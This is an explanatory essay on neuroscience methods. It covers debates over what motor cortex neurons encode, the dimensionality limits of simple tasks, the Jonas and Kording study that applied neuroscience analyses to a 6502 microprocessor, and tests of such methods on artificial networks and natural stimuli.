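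When every reach has the same length and speed, direction tuning and velocity tuning predict identical firing, so the experimenter has to change the speed to tell them apart. If the cell encodes direction alone, its curve will stay the same when the monkey reaches twice as fast. If it encodes velocity, the curve will become twice as deep, with a peak of 40 and a trough of zero.

The same ambiguity affects whole populations of cells. Georgopoulos and his colleagues combined the activity of many cells into a "population vector". Each cell contributes an arrow along its preferred direction. The arrow's length depends on how far the cell's firing is from its baseline, and the arrow is reversed if the firing is below baseline. The sum of the arrows points roughly in the direction the hand moves. For example, if four cells prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and the hand reaches at 30 degrees, their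 firing relative to baseline is proportional to 0.87, 0.5, −0.87 and −0.5, and the arrows add up to (1.73, 1), which points at exactly 30 degrees. The sum would be the same if each cell were responding to force in that direction instead. Scott (2000) asked in the subtitle of *Population vectors and motor cortex* whether the population vector is a neural code or an epiphenomenon, a by-product of something else.

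### What do motor cortex cells encode?

Researchers had a theoretical reason to search for encoded parameters. The review *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties* (2019) recounts that models from the 1960s onwards assumed the brain plans a reach by calculating its direction, path, speed and forces, and turns these into muscle commands step by step. If so, single cells should carry the intermediate results. Finding cells correlated with those quantities therefore supported the theory, but a quite different theory could also have predicted the same correlations.

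Eberhard Fetz, who had spent years recording from cells in this system, challenged the assumption in his 1992 paper *Are movement parameters recognizably coded in the activity of single neurons?*. He doubted that they are, and that the brain needs them to be, because many cells act together on the muscles to move the arm. Several commentators thought he was too pessimistic about recording from single cells. He replied in *Saving the baby* that he considered such recordings essential and meant to continue making them. He objected to inferring a cell's function from the parameter it happened to correlate with.

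One of Fetz's critics had proposed testing the same relation under many conditions. A cell that encodes the direction of a movement should follow direction whatever force the movement needs and wherever in space the monkey makes it. Fetz agreed that this would strengthen the case, but wrote that few cells in motor cortex seemed to pass. The more behaviours experimenters used, the fewer cells correlated consistently with the parameter. One would expect this if many of the original correlations came from the task, but also if cells carry mixtures of signals. The result is therefore stronger evidence against labelling each cell with a single parameter than for any particular alternative.

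Fetz's alternative was to build artificial networks that perform the same task, then compare their units with real cells. Two commentators replied that looking for resemblances between units and neurons could suffer from the same selection bias as looking for encoded parameters. Fetz accepted the point but saw an important difference, because a researcher can trace a unit's connections and show what it does, whereas in an animal "one is only guessing".

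Ashe and Georgopoulos (1994), in *Movement Parameters and Neural Activity in Motor Cortex and Area 5*, tried to separate the variables statistically. They predicted the firing of each of 290 motor cortex cells from four variables at once: the direction of the target and the hand's position, velocity and acceleration. The monkeys made five reaches to each of the eight targets in the centre-out task. Together, the four variables explained 58 per cent of the variance in the median cell's firing. Each variable was significantly related to firing in more than 80 per cent of the cells, and all four were in over two-thirds. Direction was the most important variable in 55 per cent of cells, and acceleration in fewer than 2 per cent.

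Ashe and Georgopoulos concluded that hardly any cells are specific to one parameter and that each cell codes for several. Their method was better than testing one variable at a time, because a regression with several variables can attribute a cell's activity to the right one, provided that it is included. If it is missing, the regression attributes its effect to the variables correlated with it. Statistical significance was also easy to obtain, because the analysis divided each reach into slices of a hundredth of a second. For their example cell, 40 reaches gave 1,765 data points. However, they checked the significance tests with a method that allows for the similarity of neighbouring slices and got very similar results.

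Emanuel Todorov proposed in 2000 that the missing variable was muscle activation. A muscle pulls less strongly when it is shortening fast, and less strongly again when it is already short. To produce a given force, the brain therefore has to send a larger command when the hand is moving quickly or has already moved some way. In one dimension, with no outside load, his model makes the command proportional to

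$$m\,a + b\,v + k\,x$$

where *a*, *v* and *x* are the hand's acceleration, velocity and position, *m* is the inertia of the arm (1 kg), *b* its damping (10 newtons per metre per second) and *k* its stiffness (50 newtons per metre). In a smooth 10-centimetre reach lasting half a second, velocity peaks at about 0.38 metres per second and acceleration at about 2.3 metres per second squared. The velocity term therefore reaches 3.8 newtons and the acceleration term only 2.3. A cell that did nothing except activate a muscle would look more like a velocity cell than an acceleration cell.

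Todorov then simulated 290 cells of this kind and sorted them by a method that Ashe and Georgopoulos had also used, which labels each cell with the single variable that explains most of its variance. The simulated cells had no separate signal for direction, but the method labelled 43 per cent of them as direction cells:

| Label | Real cells (%) | Simulated cells, same method (%) | Simulated cells, correct label (%) |
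|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 47 | 43 | 0 |
| Velocity | 40 | 39 | 49 |
| Position | 7 | 16 | 46 |
| Acceleration | 7 | 2 | 5 |

Georgopoulos and Ashe rejected Todorov's claim that much of the effect came from the way they transformed the firing rates before the analysis. When they repeated the analysis of the real cells without the transformation, the share of direction cells only fell from 47 to 43 per cent. Todorov answered that the method could be equally biased with and without the transformation, and that without it the method still labelled 26 per cent of his simulated cells as directional. His simulation is good evidence that the method can find direction cells where there are none. It can't show that the real direction cells are spurious, because a real population might match his simulated one in these percentages and differ from it in everything else.

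Commenting on the exchange, Stephen Scott observed that researchers who studied single joints found neural activity related to joints and muscles, while those who studied whole-arm movements found activity related to the hand. Motor physiologists were thus divided in much the same way as V4 researchers.

Shinji Kakei, Donna Hoffman and Peter Strick had meanwhile designed a task that separated muscle activity from movement direction. In 1999 they trained a monkey to move its wrist in different directions while gripping a handle with its palm down, palm up, or halfway between. Turning the forearm changes which muscles are needed for a given movement. For example, the muscles on the back of the forearm lift the hand when the palm is down, but those on the other side lift it when the palm is up. A cell that drives particular muscles should therefore change its preferred direction when the forearm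 turns, while a cell that encodes direction in space should keep it.

Of 88 directionally tuned cells, 28 behaved like muscles, 44 followed direction in space, and 16 did neither. *From Parametric Representation to Dynamical System* (2022), a review, interprets this as suggesting that muscles and movements are equally represented, although the counts favour movements. The task separated the two groups, which more repeats of the centre-out task could not have done, because with a single posture all 72 cells would have looked alike.

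Even a cell that keeps a fixed preferred direction in space can be part of a mechanism for controlling muscles. Most of the cells that followed direction in space changed their overall firing rate with posture, and Todorov pointed out that such changes may be enough to change a muscle's preferred direction. Suppose two cells that prefer 0 and 90 degrees drive the same muscle. When they contribute equally, the muscle is most active for movements at 45 degrees. If the second cell's contribution drops to 27 per cent of the first's, the muscle's preferred direction moves to 15 degrees, though neither cell's preferred direction has changed. Cells' preferred directions are also less fixed than these labels imply. According to the same review, a load applied during the movement shifted the preferred direction of most cells.

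Andrew Schwartz, who worked on the 1988 study of reaching in three dimensions, has argued for the other side. He accepts that motor cortex activity may be related to muscle activation, but thinks that relation is probably indirect and complex, while the relation to the kinematics of the movement (its direction, speed and path) is simple and robust. He also stresses that the relation to kinematics is useful, because a computer can read the intended movement from the cells, which could help restore movement to paralysed people.

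A decoder's usefulness is weak evidence about what the cells are for, since a decoder needs only a dependable correlation. Robustness is stronger evidence, because a correlation that holds across many tasks is less likely to be an accident of one of them. Schwartz's side can also use the argument from correlated variables. In 2001 he and two colleagues suggested that apparent links between motor cortex and the joints may come from the correlation between joint movements and hand movements. But in *Motor cortical prediction of EMG*, Cherian, Krucoff and Miller (2011) argue from recordings of muscle activity that a decoder based on forces may hold up well when the dynamics of the movement change. They note that kinematic and force signals stay correlated under such changes but that the nature of the correlation shifts, so a change of dynamics is a better test than another session of the same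 reaches.

Many researchers have since turned to studying how the activity of the whole population changes over time, instead of asking which parameter each cell encodes. In *Motor Cortex Latent Dynamics Encode Spatial and Temporal Arm Movement Parameters Independently*, Colins Rodriguez, Perich and colleagues (2024) recorded neurons in three monkeys making sequences of reaches to randomly placed targets. They found that each direction corresponded to a fixed path of population activity, and that speed was encoded independently of that path. The researchers still chose direction and speed in advance, but random targets make these variables less correlated with position than eight fixed lights do.

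### What eight reaches can reveal

Recording more cells does not overcome the limits of a simple task. Suppose a researcher records 1,000 cells in the centre-out task and averages each cell's firing over all the reaches to each target. Each target then has a list of 1,000 rates, which is a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. The task has eight targets, so she has only eight points. Two points always lie on a line and three on a plane, and eight points span at most seven dimensions, however many cells she records. If every cell has perfect cosine tuning, the points span only two.

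The same limit makes it easy to find apparent tuning to whatever variable a researcher favours. Each cell's tuning curve consists of only eight numbers, so a baseline plus any seven independent variables will fit it perfectly.

Real recordings contain more than eight points, because activity changes during each reach. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, describe a bound that takes this into account. They start from a result found in many brain areas, that a few dimensions capture most of the variance in the averaged activity of hundreds of neurons. This could mean that the brain works in a simple way, but their theory offers another explanation, which depends on a quantity they call neuronal task complexity (NTC).

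The idea is that neighbouring directions and neighbouring moments produce similar activity, so they shouldn't count as separate patterns. The NTC measures the range of the task in units of the distance over which activity stays similar. A reach has two task parameters, direction and time. Leaving out a constant factor, the bound for a reach is

$$\text{dimensions} \;\le\; \text{NTC} \;\approx\; \frac{\text{range of directions}}{\text{direction scale}} \times \frac{\text{duration}}{\text{time scale}}$$

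Suppose that activity stays similar over 90 degrees of reach direction and over 150 milliseconds, and that a reach lasts 600 milliseconds. The NTC is 360/90 × 600/150 = 16, so the activity can't span more than about 16 dimensions, however many neurons the researcher records. To see more dimensions, she has to vary something else in the task, such as speed, load or posture. Gao and Ganguli report that recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of monkeys making eight-direction reaches supported the idea that a small NTC explains the low dimensionality.

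Their theory also has an encouraging side for people with few electrodes. To preserve the shape of the population's activity with a fractional error of ε, a researcher needs to record *M* neurons, where

$$M \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,K \log(\text{NTC})$$

and *K* is the number of task parameters. With an error of 10 per cent, two parameters and an NTC of 16, this comes to 10 × 2 × 2.77, or 56 neurons (using natural logarithms). Doubling the NTC to 32 raises the number only to 70. But the formula assumes that the activity is spread across cells in a random way. If a signal is confined to a few rare cells, 56 neurons chosen at random will probably miss it.

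In more complex tasks, the animal may rarely repeat the same movement, which leaves the researcher with nothing to average. For single trials, Gao and Ganguli found that the number of neurons and the number of stimuli should both be larger than the number of dimensions in the activity, and larger still when the cells are noisy. In one of their simulations, a network of 5,000 neurons encodes stimuli in 20 dimensions. A researcher who presented eight stimuli could record all 5,000 neurons and still miss most of those dimensions.

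*How the brain might work* (2017) concludes that the low-dimensional signals seen in the brain may be an artefact of overly simple tasks. This is plausible where the measured number of dimensions is close to the bound. If the number is far below it, something about the circuit or the noise must also be keeping the activity simple. Even then, we could infer little about what the circuit computes. *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (2026) reports that networks with random connections can match the dimensionality of real recordings too.

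## What did neuroscience's methods find in a microprocessor?

Arguments over what a cell in motor cortex encodes are hard to settle because nobody has the right answer to check against. Todorov avoided this problem by simulating cells whose workings he had chosen. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried something similar on a larger scale. They treated a chip from an early video game console as if it were a brain, applied a range of popular neuroscience methods to it, and compared the results with what engineers know about the chip. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes the circular problem they wanted to solve, which is that neuroscientists need the right data to tell whether their algorithms are useful, but need tested algorithms to tell whether their data are useful.

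A humorous essay by a cell biologist inspired the microprocessor study. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) followed his mathematics teacher's advice to test an approach on a problem with a known solution. He imagined biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio. They buy many working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One researcher finds that the music depends on a long metal object (evidently the aerial) and names it the Most Important Component. Another finds a different object that some radios need instead. The two camps argue until somebody discovers a switch that determines which object a radio needs.

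Lazebnik's biologists could replace a part that had visibly burnt out. They would probably fail if a tunable part were at the wrong setting, because neither the look of the parts nor their connections would reveal it. He blamed the lack of a formal, quantitative language like the one engineers use in circuit diagrams. But this was a thought experiment, and he had no results to report. (The diagram for his own radio was lost, which he gives as part of the reason why it stayed broken.)

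### What a correct account of the chip looks like

The chip was the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor used in early Apple, Commodore and Atari machines. Before the study, a group of enthusiasts had dissolved the casing with hot acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how 3,510 of its transistors (electrically controlled switches) are connected. Their simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

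An engineering student would explain the chip roughly as follows. A clock signal keeps the parts in step. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, and a circuit called the decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts on or off. Registers hold the numbers the chip is working on, one byte each. The arithmetic unit adds or subtracts them, and the chip stores the result in a register or in memory before it fetches the next instruction. A game is a long sequence of such instructions.

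Each part also has an explanation one level down. The arithmetic unit contains an adder, which consists of smaller circuits that add single binary digits. For two digits *a* and *b*, the simplest of these circuits computes

$$\text{sum} = a \text{ XOR } b \qquad\qquad \text{carry} = a \text{ AND } b$$

Adding two binary digits gives a sum digit, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1, and a carry digit, which is 1 if both are. So 1 + 1 gives a carry of 1 and a sum of 0, or 10, which is two in binary. A few transistors are enough to compute each digit, so an engineer can follow an addition from the program down to individual transistors. Jonas and Kording hoped that a good analysis would at least point towards this kind of account.

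The researchers ran three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and called them the chip's behaviours. Nobody could play the games, because the simulation was too slow and the enthusiasts had not reconstructed the hardware for a joystick, so the researchers simulated ten seconds of each game starting up. They also had a fourth game, *Asteroids*, but used only the three that reliably produced pictures.

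### Wiring and removals

Many neuroscientists hope for a complete wiring diagram of a brain. Jonas and Kording already had one for the chip, and they applied their own statistical method to the part of it around three registers. The method sorts transistors into types, assuming that the chance of a connection between two transistors depends on their types and the distance between them. One type contained clock-driven transistors that store digits. Two others mostly served as inverters, which turn 1s into 0s and 0s into 1s. Another controlled the flow of data between the registers and a shared set of wires.

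This was one of the more successful analyses, since the groups do correspond to roles. A biologist would naturally call them cell types, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups differ in how those transistors are connected. Only people who knew the chip could name the roles, and a list of inverters and storage elements falls far short of explaining what the circuit computes. The diagram was more useful for building the simulation, which nobody could have done without it.

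The researchers then damaged the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Effect of the damage | Number of transistors | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No game stopped | 1,565 | 45 |
| One game stopped | 186 | 5 |
| Two games stopped | 200 | 6 |
| All three games stopped | 1,560 | 44 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

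A neuroscientist might conclude that some of the 186 are *Donkey Kong* transistors. Jonas joked that one of them must give Mario his urge to fight the ape, in an interview quoted in SelfAwarePatterns' *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017). In the paper, he and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading", because each transistor belongs to a simple circuit, such as an adder, that any program can use.

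An invented example shows how damage to an adder could stop only one game. Suppose the fault prevents the adder from carrying into its eighth and last binary digit, which is worth 128. The damaged chip still gets 100 + 20 right, because the total is below 128, but it computes 100 + 60 as 32, because it loses the 128. If only *Donkey Kong* adds numbers that need this carry while starting up, no other game fails.

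Whether a part looks specialised therefore depends on which games the researchers run. Suppose a general-purpose part matters to any one game with probability *p*, independently of the others. If the researchers run *n* games, the probability that damaging this part stops exactly one of them is

$$n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1}$$

With *p* = 0.3, the probability that a part seems to matter to exactly one game is 44 per cent for three games but only 12 per cent for ten. The probability that it seems to do nothing falls from 34 per cent to 3 per cent. A larger set of games would probably have exposed many of the false specialists, and might have shown that some of the 1,565 apparently unnecessary transistors do matter. The test was also lenient, because a chip that drew one picture and then crashed still counted as working. But to learn that a part belonged to an adder, the researchers would have needed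 to look at what went wrong inside the chip as well as which games stopped, however many games they used.

### Tuning, rhythms and links between regions

To plot tuning curves, Jonas and Kording counted a spike each time a transistor switched from off to on. They then compared each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the pixel the console had last displayed. They used *Space Invaders* because it covered the range of brightness most evenly. A few transistors were strongly tuned. Some had a single preferred brightness, and others had more complicated curves.

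The paper shows five of these transistors, and none directly sets a pixel's brightness. The console draws the picture with a separate chip, as The Economist's *Through a glass, darkly* pointed out in January 2017. The tuning probably comes from differences between stages of the game. If a program fills in a dark background at one stage and draws bright aliens at another, any transistor that is more active during the second stage will seem tuned to bright pixels.

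This is a streetlight error of the mislabelling kind. As with many of the disputed labels in motor cortex, it arose because the tested variable was correlated with others. The researchers could have exposed the mistake by changing the aliens' colours in the program's data but not its instructions. A transistor that follows the stage of the game would behave much as before, so its preferred brightness would appear to change.

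They also examined how 64 randomly chosen transistors fire together. Most pairs were only weakly correlated, but when the researchers assumed that the transistors were independent, they badly mispredicted how many would switch on at the same moment. Biologists have found the same combination of weak pairwise and strong overall correlation in real neurons, and often hope that it will reveal how the neurons interact. Since it also appears in the chip, where the interactions are very simple, it is poor evidence for any particular mechanism.

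Neuroscientists often record the average activity of a region instead of single cells. When Jonas and Kording averaged the switching of neighbouring transistors, they got traces that looked rather like brain signals, with different rhythms in different regions. The strength of the rhythms fell off with frequency roughly as a power law. In a brain, many researchers would take this as a sign of self-organised criticality, in which a system keeps itself at the boundary between two kinds of behaviour. That explanation is implausible for the chip, whose rhythms are by-products of the computation and reveal little about how information flows through it. Although Jonas and Kording knew the chip's design, they had expected the spectrum to have much sharper peaks.

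Next they used the averages to look for influences between regions, with a method called Granger causality. The idea is to predict the activity *Y* of one region from its own past, and then to check whether adding the past of another region, *X*, improves the prediction:

$$Y_t = \sum_i a_i Y_{t-i} + e_t \qquad\qquad Y_t = \sum_i a'_i Y_{t-i} + \sum_i b_i X_{t-i} + e'_t$$

Here *e* and *e′* are the errors of the two predictions. If the second error is reliably smaller, *X* is said to "Granger-cause" *Y*. A common measure of strength is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the error variances. If the variance falls from 10 to 8, for example, the strength is ln(10/8), or about 0.22. The version used on the chip also accounts for the other recorded regions, in case an influence passes through one of them.

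Some of the links the method found were right. The decoder does affect the status bits (single digits that record facts about the latest result), and the registers do affect the accumulator, where the chip collects the results of arithmetic. But in *Donkey Kong* the method also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's real influence on the registers. The wiring is the same in every game, so these differences between games reflect the activity each game produces. Without the chip's design, a researcher could not have told the true links from the false one.

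### Six components and 25 known signals

The last analysis used all the transistors at once and did not begin with a variable such as brightness. Jonas and Kording put the recording into a table *V* with 3,510 rows, one per transistor, and 100,000 columns, one per time step. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates *V* as the product of two much smaller tables without negative numbers:

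$$V \approx WH, \qquad \text{with } W \text{ and } H \text{ chosen to minimise } \|V - WH\|^2$$

With six components, *W* has six columns, which show how strongly each transistor takes part in each component. *H* has six rows, which show how strong each component is at each moment. The method replaces 351 million numbers with about 621,000.

To interpret the components, the researchers correlated each one with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One component closely followed the chip's clock. Another followed a second clock signal, which is high when the first is low, and a third followed the signal that indicates whether the chip is reading from memory or writing to it. The factorisation had extracted these important signals without any labels. In a study of the brain, researchers would probably have taken such matches as a sign that these variables matter to the brain. Here the matches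 gave little insight, because knowing that a chip has a clock does not reveal that it fetches instructions or explain how it adds.

The matches also depended on human judgment more than they may seem to. The researchers chose six components because that number gave the most interpretable results, and they chose particularly interpretable examples to show. With six components and 25 signals, they had 150 correlations to choose from. The list of signals came from people who knew the chip. If a component had followed a signal outside the list, the researchers would have left it unnamed or named it after the listed signal it most resembled. So the streetlight problem can still arise when researchers label the results of a data-driven method, even if it didn't affect how the method produced them.

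Jonas and Kording suggest several reasons for the poor result. Starting up three games uses only some of the chip's functions, and the factorisation cannot reveal a computation that never took place. It also cannot represent the chip's hierarchy of parts, and it is linear, whereas transistors are not. The adder shows why linearity matters. If *a* and *b* are random digits, the carry digit has a correlation of 0.58 with each of them, but the sum digit has a correlation of zero with each, because knowing *a* alone leaves the sum equally likely to be 0 or 1. Someone who looked only at pairwise correlations would see that the carry depends on the inputs but miss that the sum does too, even though the two inputs together fully determine it.

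### How much of this was the fault of the stimuli?

A better choice of stimuli might have prevented the brightness tuning and many of the apparent *Donkey Kong* transistors, but the stimuli are harder to blame for the other results. The researchers meant the games as naturalistic behaviour. They recorded every transistor, so they could not have overlooked the quiet ones the way Olshausen believes experimenters do in V1. They also used a data-driven method. These are the usual remedies for the streetlight problem, yet none of the analyses led to an account of the chip like the engineer's.

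However, the study is a weak test of natural stimuli. Ten seconds of start-up with no player is a small part of a chip's ordinary use, and the researchers varied the input only by switching between games. The results are stronger evidence against the belief that neuroscience mainly lacks data and that bigger recordings will lead to understanding, which is the belief Jonas and Kording were attacking.

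Jonas and Kording write that removing transistors would have told them more if the chip had behaved less naturally, doing the same mathematical operation at every step. If it only added pairs of numbers, damage to the adder would spoil the answers, but so would damage to the parts that every instruction needs, such as the clock. The experimenter could separate the two by running another program that never adds. Transistors that mattered only for the first program would very likely be part of the adder or of the circuits that control it. Jonas and Kording did not try this because, they say, biologists can't yet make an animal's brain perform one operation at a time.

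This is a good argument for controlled stimuli, but it depends on knowing which operation to isolate. According to the paper, the researchers could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. A researcher who had never thought of addition might have isolated the brightness of a pixel just as carefully.

### Is the comparison fair?

Several critics thought a chip was too unlike a brain for the results to mean much. Gaël Varoquaux, a machine-learning specialist in France, told The Economist that the 6502 was about as different from a brain as it could be, since it runs its instructions in sequence while a brain does many things at once. He also pointed out that neuroscience has made real progress, for example in understanding how the visual system handles lines and shapes. Jonas acknowledged both points. He and Kording had warned against generalising from processors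 to brains, but they saw little reason to expect the methods to do better on a brain. In most ways the chip should have been easier to study, because it is small, has no random noise, and allows any intervention an experimenter can think of.

Lazebnik had answered a similar objection about cells by saying that an approach which works badly on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complex one. That is reasonable unless the approach relies on a property that only the complex system has. In *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a neuroscientist who blogs as vigji proposes that one such property is a lack of separation between levels. Engineers deliberately kept the chip's levels separate so that a programmer can write a game without thinking about transistors, whereas brains develop and learn by gradually changing their neurons and the connections between them. This may tie the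 activity of single neurons more closely to things in the animal's world. Training changes an artificial network in a similar way, and vigji suggests that this is why the same tools find more in brains and networks than in the chip. He presents this as a guess, and it would be hard to test without a system that resembled a brain in other respects but had separate levels.

SelfAwarePatterns makes a related criticism of the removals. Damage to a particular brain region very often removes a particular ability, which would be unexpected if the brain were a general-purpose computer like the 6502. On this view, asking whether a damaged chip can run *Donkey Kong* confuses the hardware with the software, and a more relevant test would be whether the chip can still do general computing.

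These differences affect how often the methods mislead neuroscientists, so we can't learn that from the chip. But the chip does show that the inferences are unsafe by themselves. A transistor can be strongly tuned to brightness without having a direct role in producing it, so strong tuning is not enough to establish a role. A researcher who infers a neuron's role from its tuning needs some further reason to think that neurons are different.

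When Jonas and Kording answered questions from the public in *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), one reader raised the small number of behaviours they had tested. The reader argued that biologists can test a monkey on a much wider range of tasks, and so may discover that damage to an area impairs reaching but not grasping. Jonas replied that the chip can in principle run any program, though he agreed that this small processor had a limited set of behaviours and was perhaps closer to a worm than to a mouse. The reader's argument was stronger, because the researchers only watched the chip start three games, and the calculation above suggests that a wider range of behaviours would have removed many of the errors. In the same session, Kording recommended experiments that separate one behaviour from the others, which is much the same remedy as the reader had described.

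Another complaint was that competent neuroscientists would not use the methods so crudely. Jonas said one response to the paper was that it just showed he was a bad experimentalist. Others agreed with his criticism of every method except the one they used. The paper does describe its own use of the methods as naive, and a careful experimenter would have added controls, such as changing the aliens' colours.

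But there is evidence that crude use is common. Kording said in the question session that every experimentalist with whom he had discussed Granger causality wanted to read its links as causes, while the statisticians who compute them know that they are only regularities in the data. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, describes a different fault, in which researchers fail to test a new idea against well-established facts and so present existing knowledge as a discovery. He estimates that this has affected more than three thousand studies. Neither source shows that the specific mistakes made with the chip are common, but together they make it hard to dismiss the study as a caricature.

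### Testing methods where the answer can be checked

Other researchers have tested their tools on systems whose workings they know. Petersen (2021) describes a simulator called NAOMi, which produces artificial microscope recordings of brain activity, including the distortions that real imaging adds. Because the researchers know the true activity, they can measure how well their software recovers it. This tests an early step in the analysis but not how researchers interpret the activity.

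*System Identification of Neural Systems* tests a later step, in which researchers compare an artificial network with recordings from a brain and often take a good match as evidence that the brain works in a similar way. The study replaced the recordings with the activity of models whose design was known, and checked whether the standard comparisons would identify the right model. Their success was quite variable, so a good match with real recordings is weaker evidence than it seems.

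In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposes testing the methods on artificial networks, which avoids some of the objections to the chip. Like neurons, the units of an artificial network combine inputs from many others and work in parallel, and training shapes the whole network for its task. Researchers can still record every unit and change anything they like. But some methods don't transfer well. Most artificial networks have no internal noise, so an experimenter studying how units share noise would have to add it, and the results would depend on how she did so. Rhythms are also hard to study in these networks, although Jonas and Kording could study them in the chip.

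Jonas and Kording chose a system they understood completely, whereas Lindsay counts it as an advantage that nobody fully understands how a trained network works, because researchers who already know the answer may credit a method with finding it when their own knowledge helped. Jonas and Kording's factorisation of the chip is open to this criticism, since they picked the number of components that they found easiest to interpret. But because they knew the chip's design, they could say with confidence that the brightness tuning was misleading.

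Lindsay would instead judge a method by whether it leads to a prediction that a further experiment confirms. She suggests four grades. A method gets the lowest grade if its result is null or unintelligible, the second if the result gives some intuition but no clear idea for an experiment, the third if the result suggests an experiment, and the highest if that experiment comes out as predicted.

Her worked example is a network that has learned to recognise handwritten digits despite various kinds of visual noise. The method under test is demixed principal component analysis, which looks for a few patterns of activity that each vary with only one property of the input. Suppose that 90 per cent of the variance in one pattern comes from which digit the picture shows, and 90 per cent in another comes from the type of noise. This suggests that the network separates the two kinds of information.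 If so, removing the noise-related patterns from the activity should make the network better at recognising digits, and if it does, the method earns the highest grade in this case. If the patterns each vary with both digit and noise, the analysis is inconclusive and gives no prediction to test.

Such an experiment could easily prove the method wrong, which makes it much more informative than another tuning curve. A success would confirm that the noise-related patterns can be removed, but an engineer's account would also have to explain how the network recognises a digit. The method would not reveal any other property, because the researcher chose to separate only digit identity and noise type.

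Lindsay wants researchers to try each method on many networks, decide on the tests in advance and publish the failures too. Her paper proposes this programme but doesn't report that anyone has carried it out. Its table of outcomes for three methods on four networks seems to be only an illustration of how researchers might record their results. Lindsay and David Bau made the same case in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, arguing that neuroscience's tools badly need testing and that researchers could test them on artificial networks.

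Several studies that Lindsay reviews examined how selective single units in neural networks are, which is the property that tuning curves measure in neurons. Meta AI (2020) gives the example of a unit that becomes active for pictures of cats and not for other pictures. The studies found that selectivity mattered far less to a network's performance than neuroscientists' emphasis on it would suggest, and that strongly selective units could even be associated with worse performance.

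In 2019, Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested representational similarity analysis, which compares two systems by checking whether they treat the same pairs of inputs as alike. They applied it to recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another. The results depended partly on features of the networks unrelated to their function. When the researchers analysed how the networks' activity changed over time, they got a more consistent picture of the computation.

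## What changed when experimenters used natural stimuli?

The games in the microprocessor study were a weak test of natural stimuli, partly because nobody played them. Vision researchers have run much stronger tests since the 1990s. They have compared how animals and people respond to gratings with how they respond to photographs, films and computer-made patterns that share some properties of ordinary scenes.

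*Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System* (Price and Gavornik, 2022) explains a theoretical reason to expect natural stimuli to give different results. According to efficient coding theory, a sensory system saves energy by using few spikes for what it can predict and more for surprises. A code that suits one kind of input is wasteful for another, so a brain adapted to ordinary scenes may respond differently to stripes. A common criticism is that the theory treats all information as equally valuable, whereas a frog gains more from noticing flies than from compressing the whole scene.

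### What makes ordinary scenes special

In a photograph, neighbouring points usually have similar brightness, and the power spectrum quantifies this similarity. Any image is a sum of gratings with different stripe widths and orientations. A grating's spatial frequency *f* is its number of light-dark cycles per degree of visual angle, so fine stripes have a high frequency. The power spectrum *P*(*f*) shows how strong the gratings are at each frequency. In natural scenes, power falls roughly as 1/*f*², so doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter.

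Victor explains why. Imagine walking a few steps into a forest. Some trees are now behind you and the distant ones look larger, but the view is still a typical view of a forest. If the statistics don't change as everything gets larger, no size of detail can be special, and the total power between *f* and 2*f* must be the same for every *f*. Adding up the power over all orientations gives

$$\int_f^{2f} \frac{C}{u^2}\, 2\pi u \, du = 2\pi C \ln 2$$

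where *C* is a constant. The result doesn't depend on *f*, and 1/*f*² is the only spectrum for which this is true. The argument assumes solid objects that hide one another. In mammograms, where partly transparent tissue fills the space and the viewing distance is fixed, the spectrum falls as 1/*f*³ instead.

Natural sounds have similar regularities. Richard Voss and John Clarke reported in 1975 that loudness fluctuations in speech and music have a spectrum of roughly 1/*f*, so slow changes are stronger than fast ones. In 1995 Fred Rieke and two colleagues found that nerve fibres from a bullfrog's ear carried information more efficiently about noise with the spectrum of frog calls than about noise with a flat spectrum.

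But the spectrum leaves out most of what makes a picture look natural. A computer can generate random images with a 1/*f*² spectrum, and they look like formless blotches. They lack edges, which depend on how the gratings line up. For example, the sum

$$\sin x + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3x + \tfrac{1}{5}\sin 5x + \dots$$

gives a row of sharp borders between light and dark. The power of its components (1, 1/9, 1/25 and so on) also follows 1/*f*². At each border, all the components cross zero together. If you slide each one sideways by a random amount, the borders disappear but the power spectrum stays the same. An edge is therefore a correlation across scales, in which coarse and fine patterns change at the same place.

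### Why responses to gratings don't add up

An experimenter can predict a linear cell's response to any image from its responses to single pixels or gratings. Many cells in the cortex are not linear, and a standard description of some of them is the energy model. As Jaini and Burge (2017), in *Linking normative models of natural tasks to descriptive models of neural response*, describe it, the cell applies two filters to the image, squares the two results and adds them. (A filter here is a weighted sum of the pixels.)

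If a cell squares its filter's output, its responses to single gratings aren't enough to predict its response to a combination, even with only one filter. Suppose grating A gives a filter output of 3 and grating B gives 2. The cell's responses to them separately are 9 and 4, but its response to both together is (3 + 2)² = 25, not 13. If grating B slides by half a cycle, so that its light stripes become dark, its filter output becomes −2. The response to B alone is still 4, but the response to both together falls to 1. An experimenter who showed only single gratings would record 9 and 4 in both cases, and couldn't tell whether the combination would produce 25 or 1. She would miss the effect of the gratings' alignment, which is what distinguishes an edge from a blotch.

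She could test combinations too. On the 10-by-10-pixel screen from earlier, she would need 100 tests of single pixels and 4,950 of pairs for a cell that only squares its inputs. If combinations of three pixels mattered as well, she would need another 161,700 tests, and she wouldn't know in advance where to stop. Victor sees natural stimuli as a shortcut to the small part of this space in which a cell responds.

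### Natural films in the monkey's visual cortex

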